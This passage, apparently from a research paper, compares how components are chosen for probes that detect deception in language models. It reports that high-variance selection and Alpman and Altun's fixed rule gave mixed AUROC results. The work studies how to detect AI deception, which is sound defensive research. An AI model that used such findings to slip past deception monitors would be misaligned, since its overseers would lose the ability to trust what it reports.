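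Taking the same number of components with the most variance did far worse than the search on both datasets. Alpman and Altun found that high-variance directions match better between models, but a good match doesn't make a direction relevant to deception. Their own fixed rule, which limited logistic probes to the directions in which the anchors varied most, raised AUROC by 0.07 for true answers but lowered it by 0.09 for unsafe prompts and 0.12 for hard problems.
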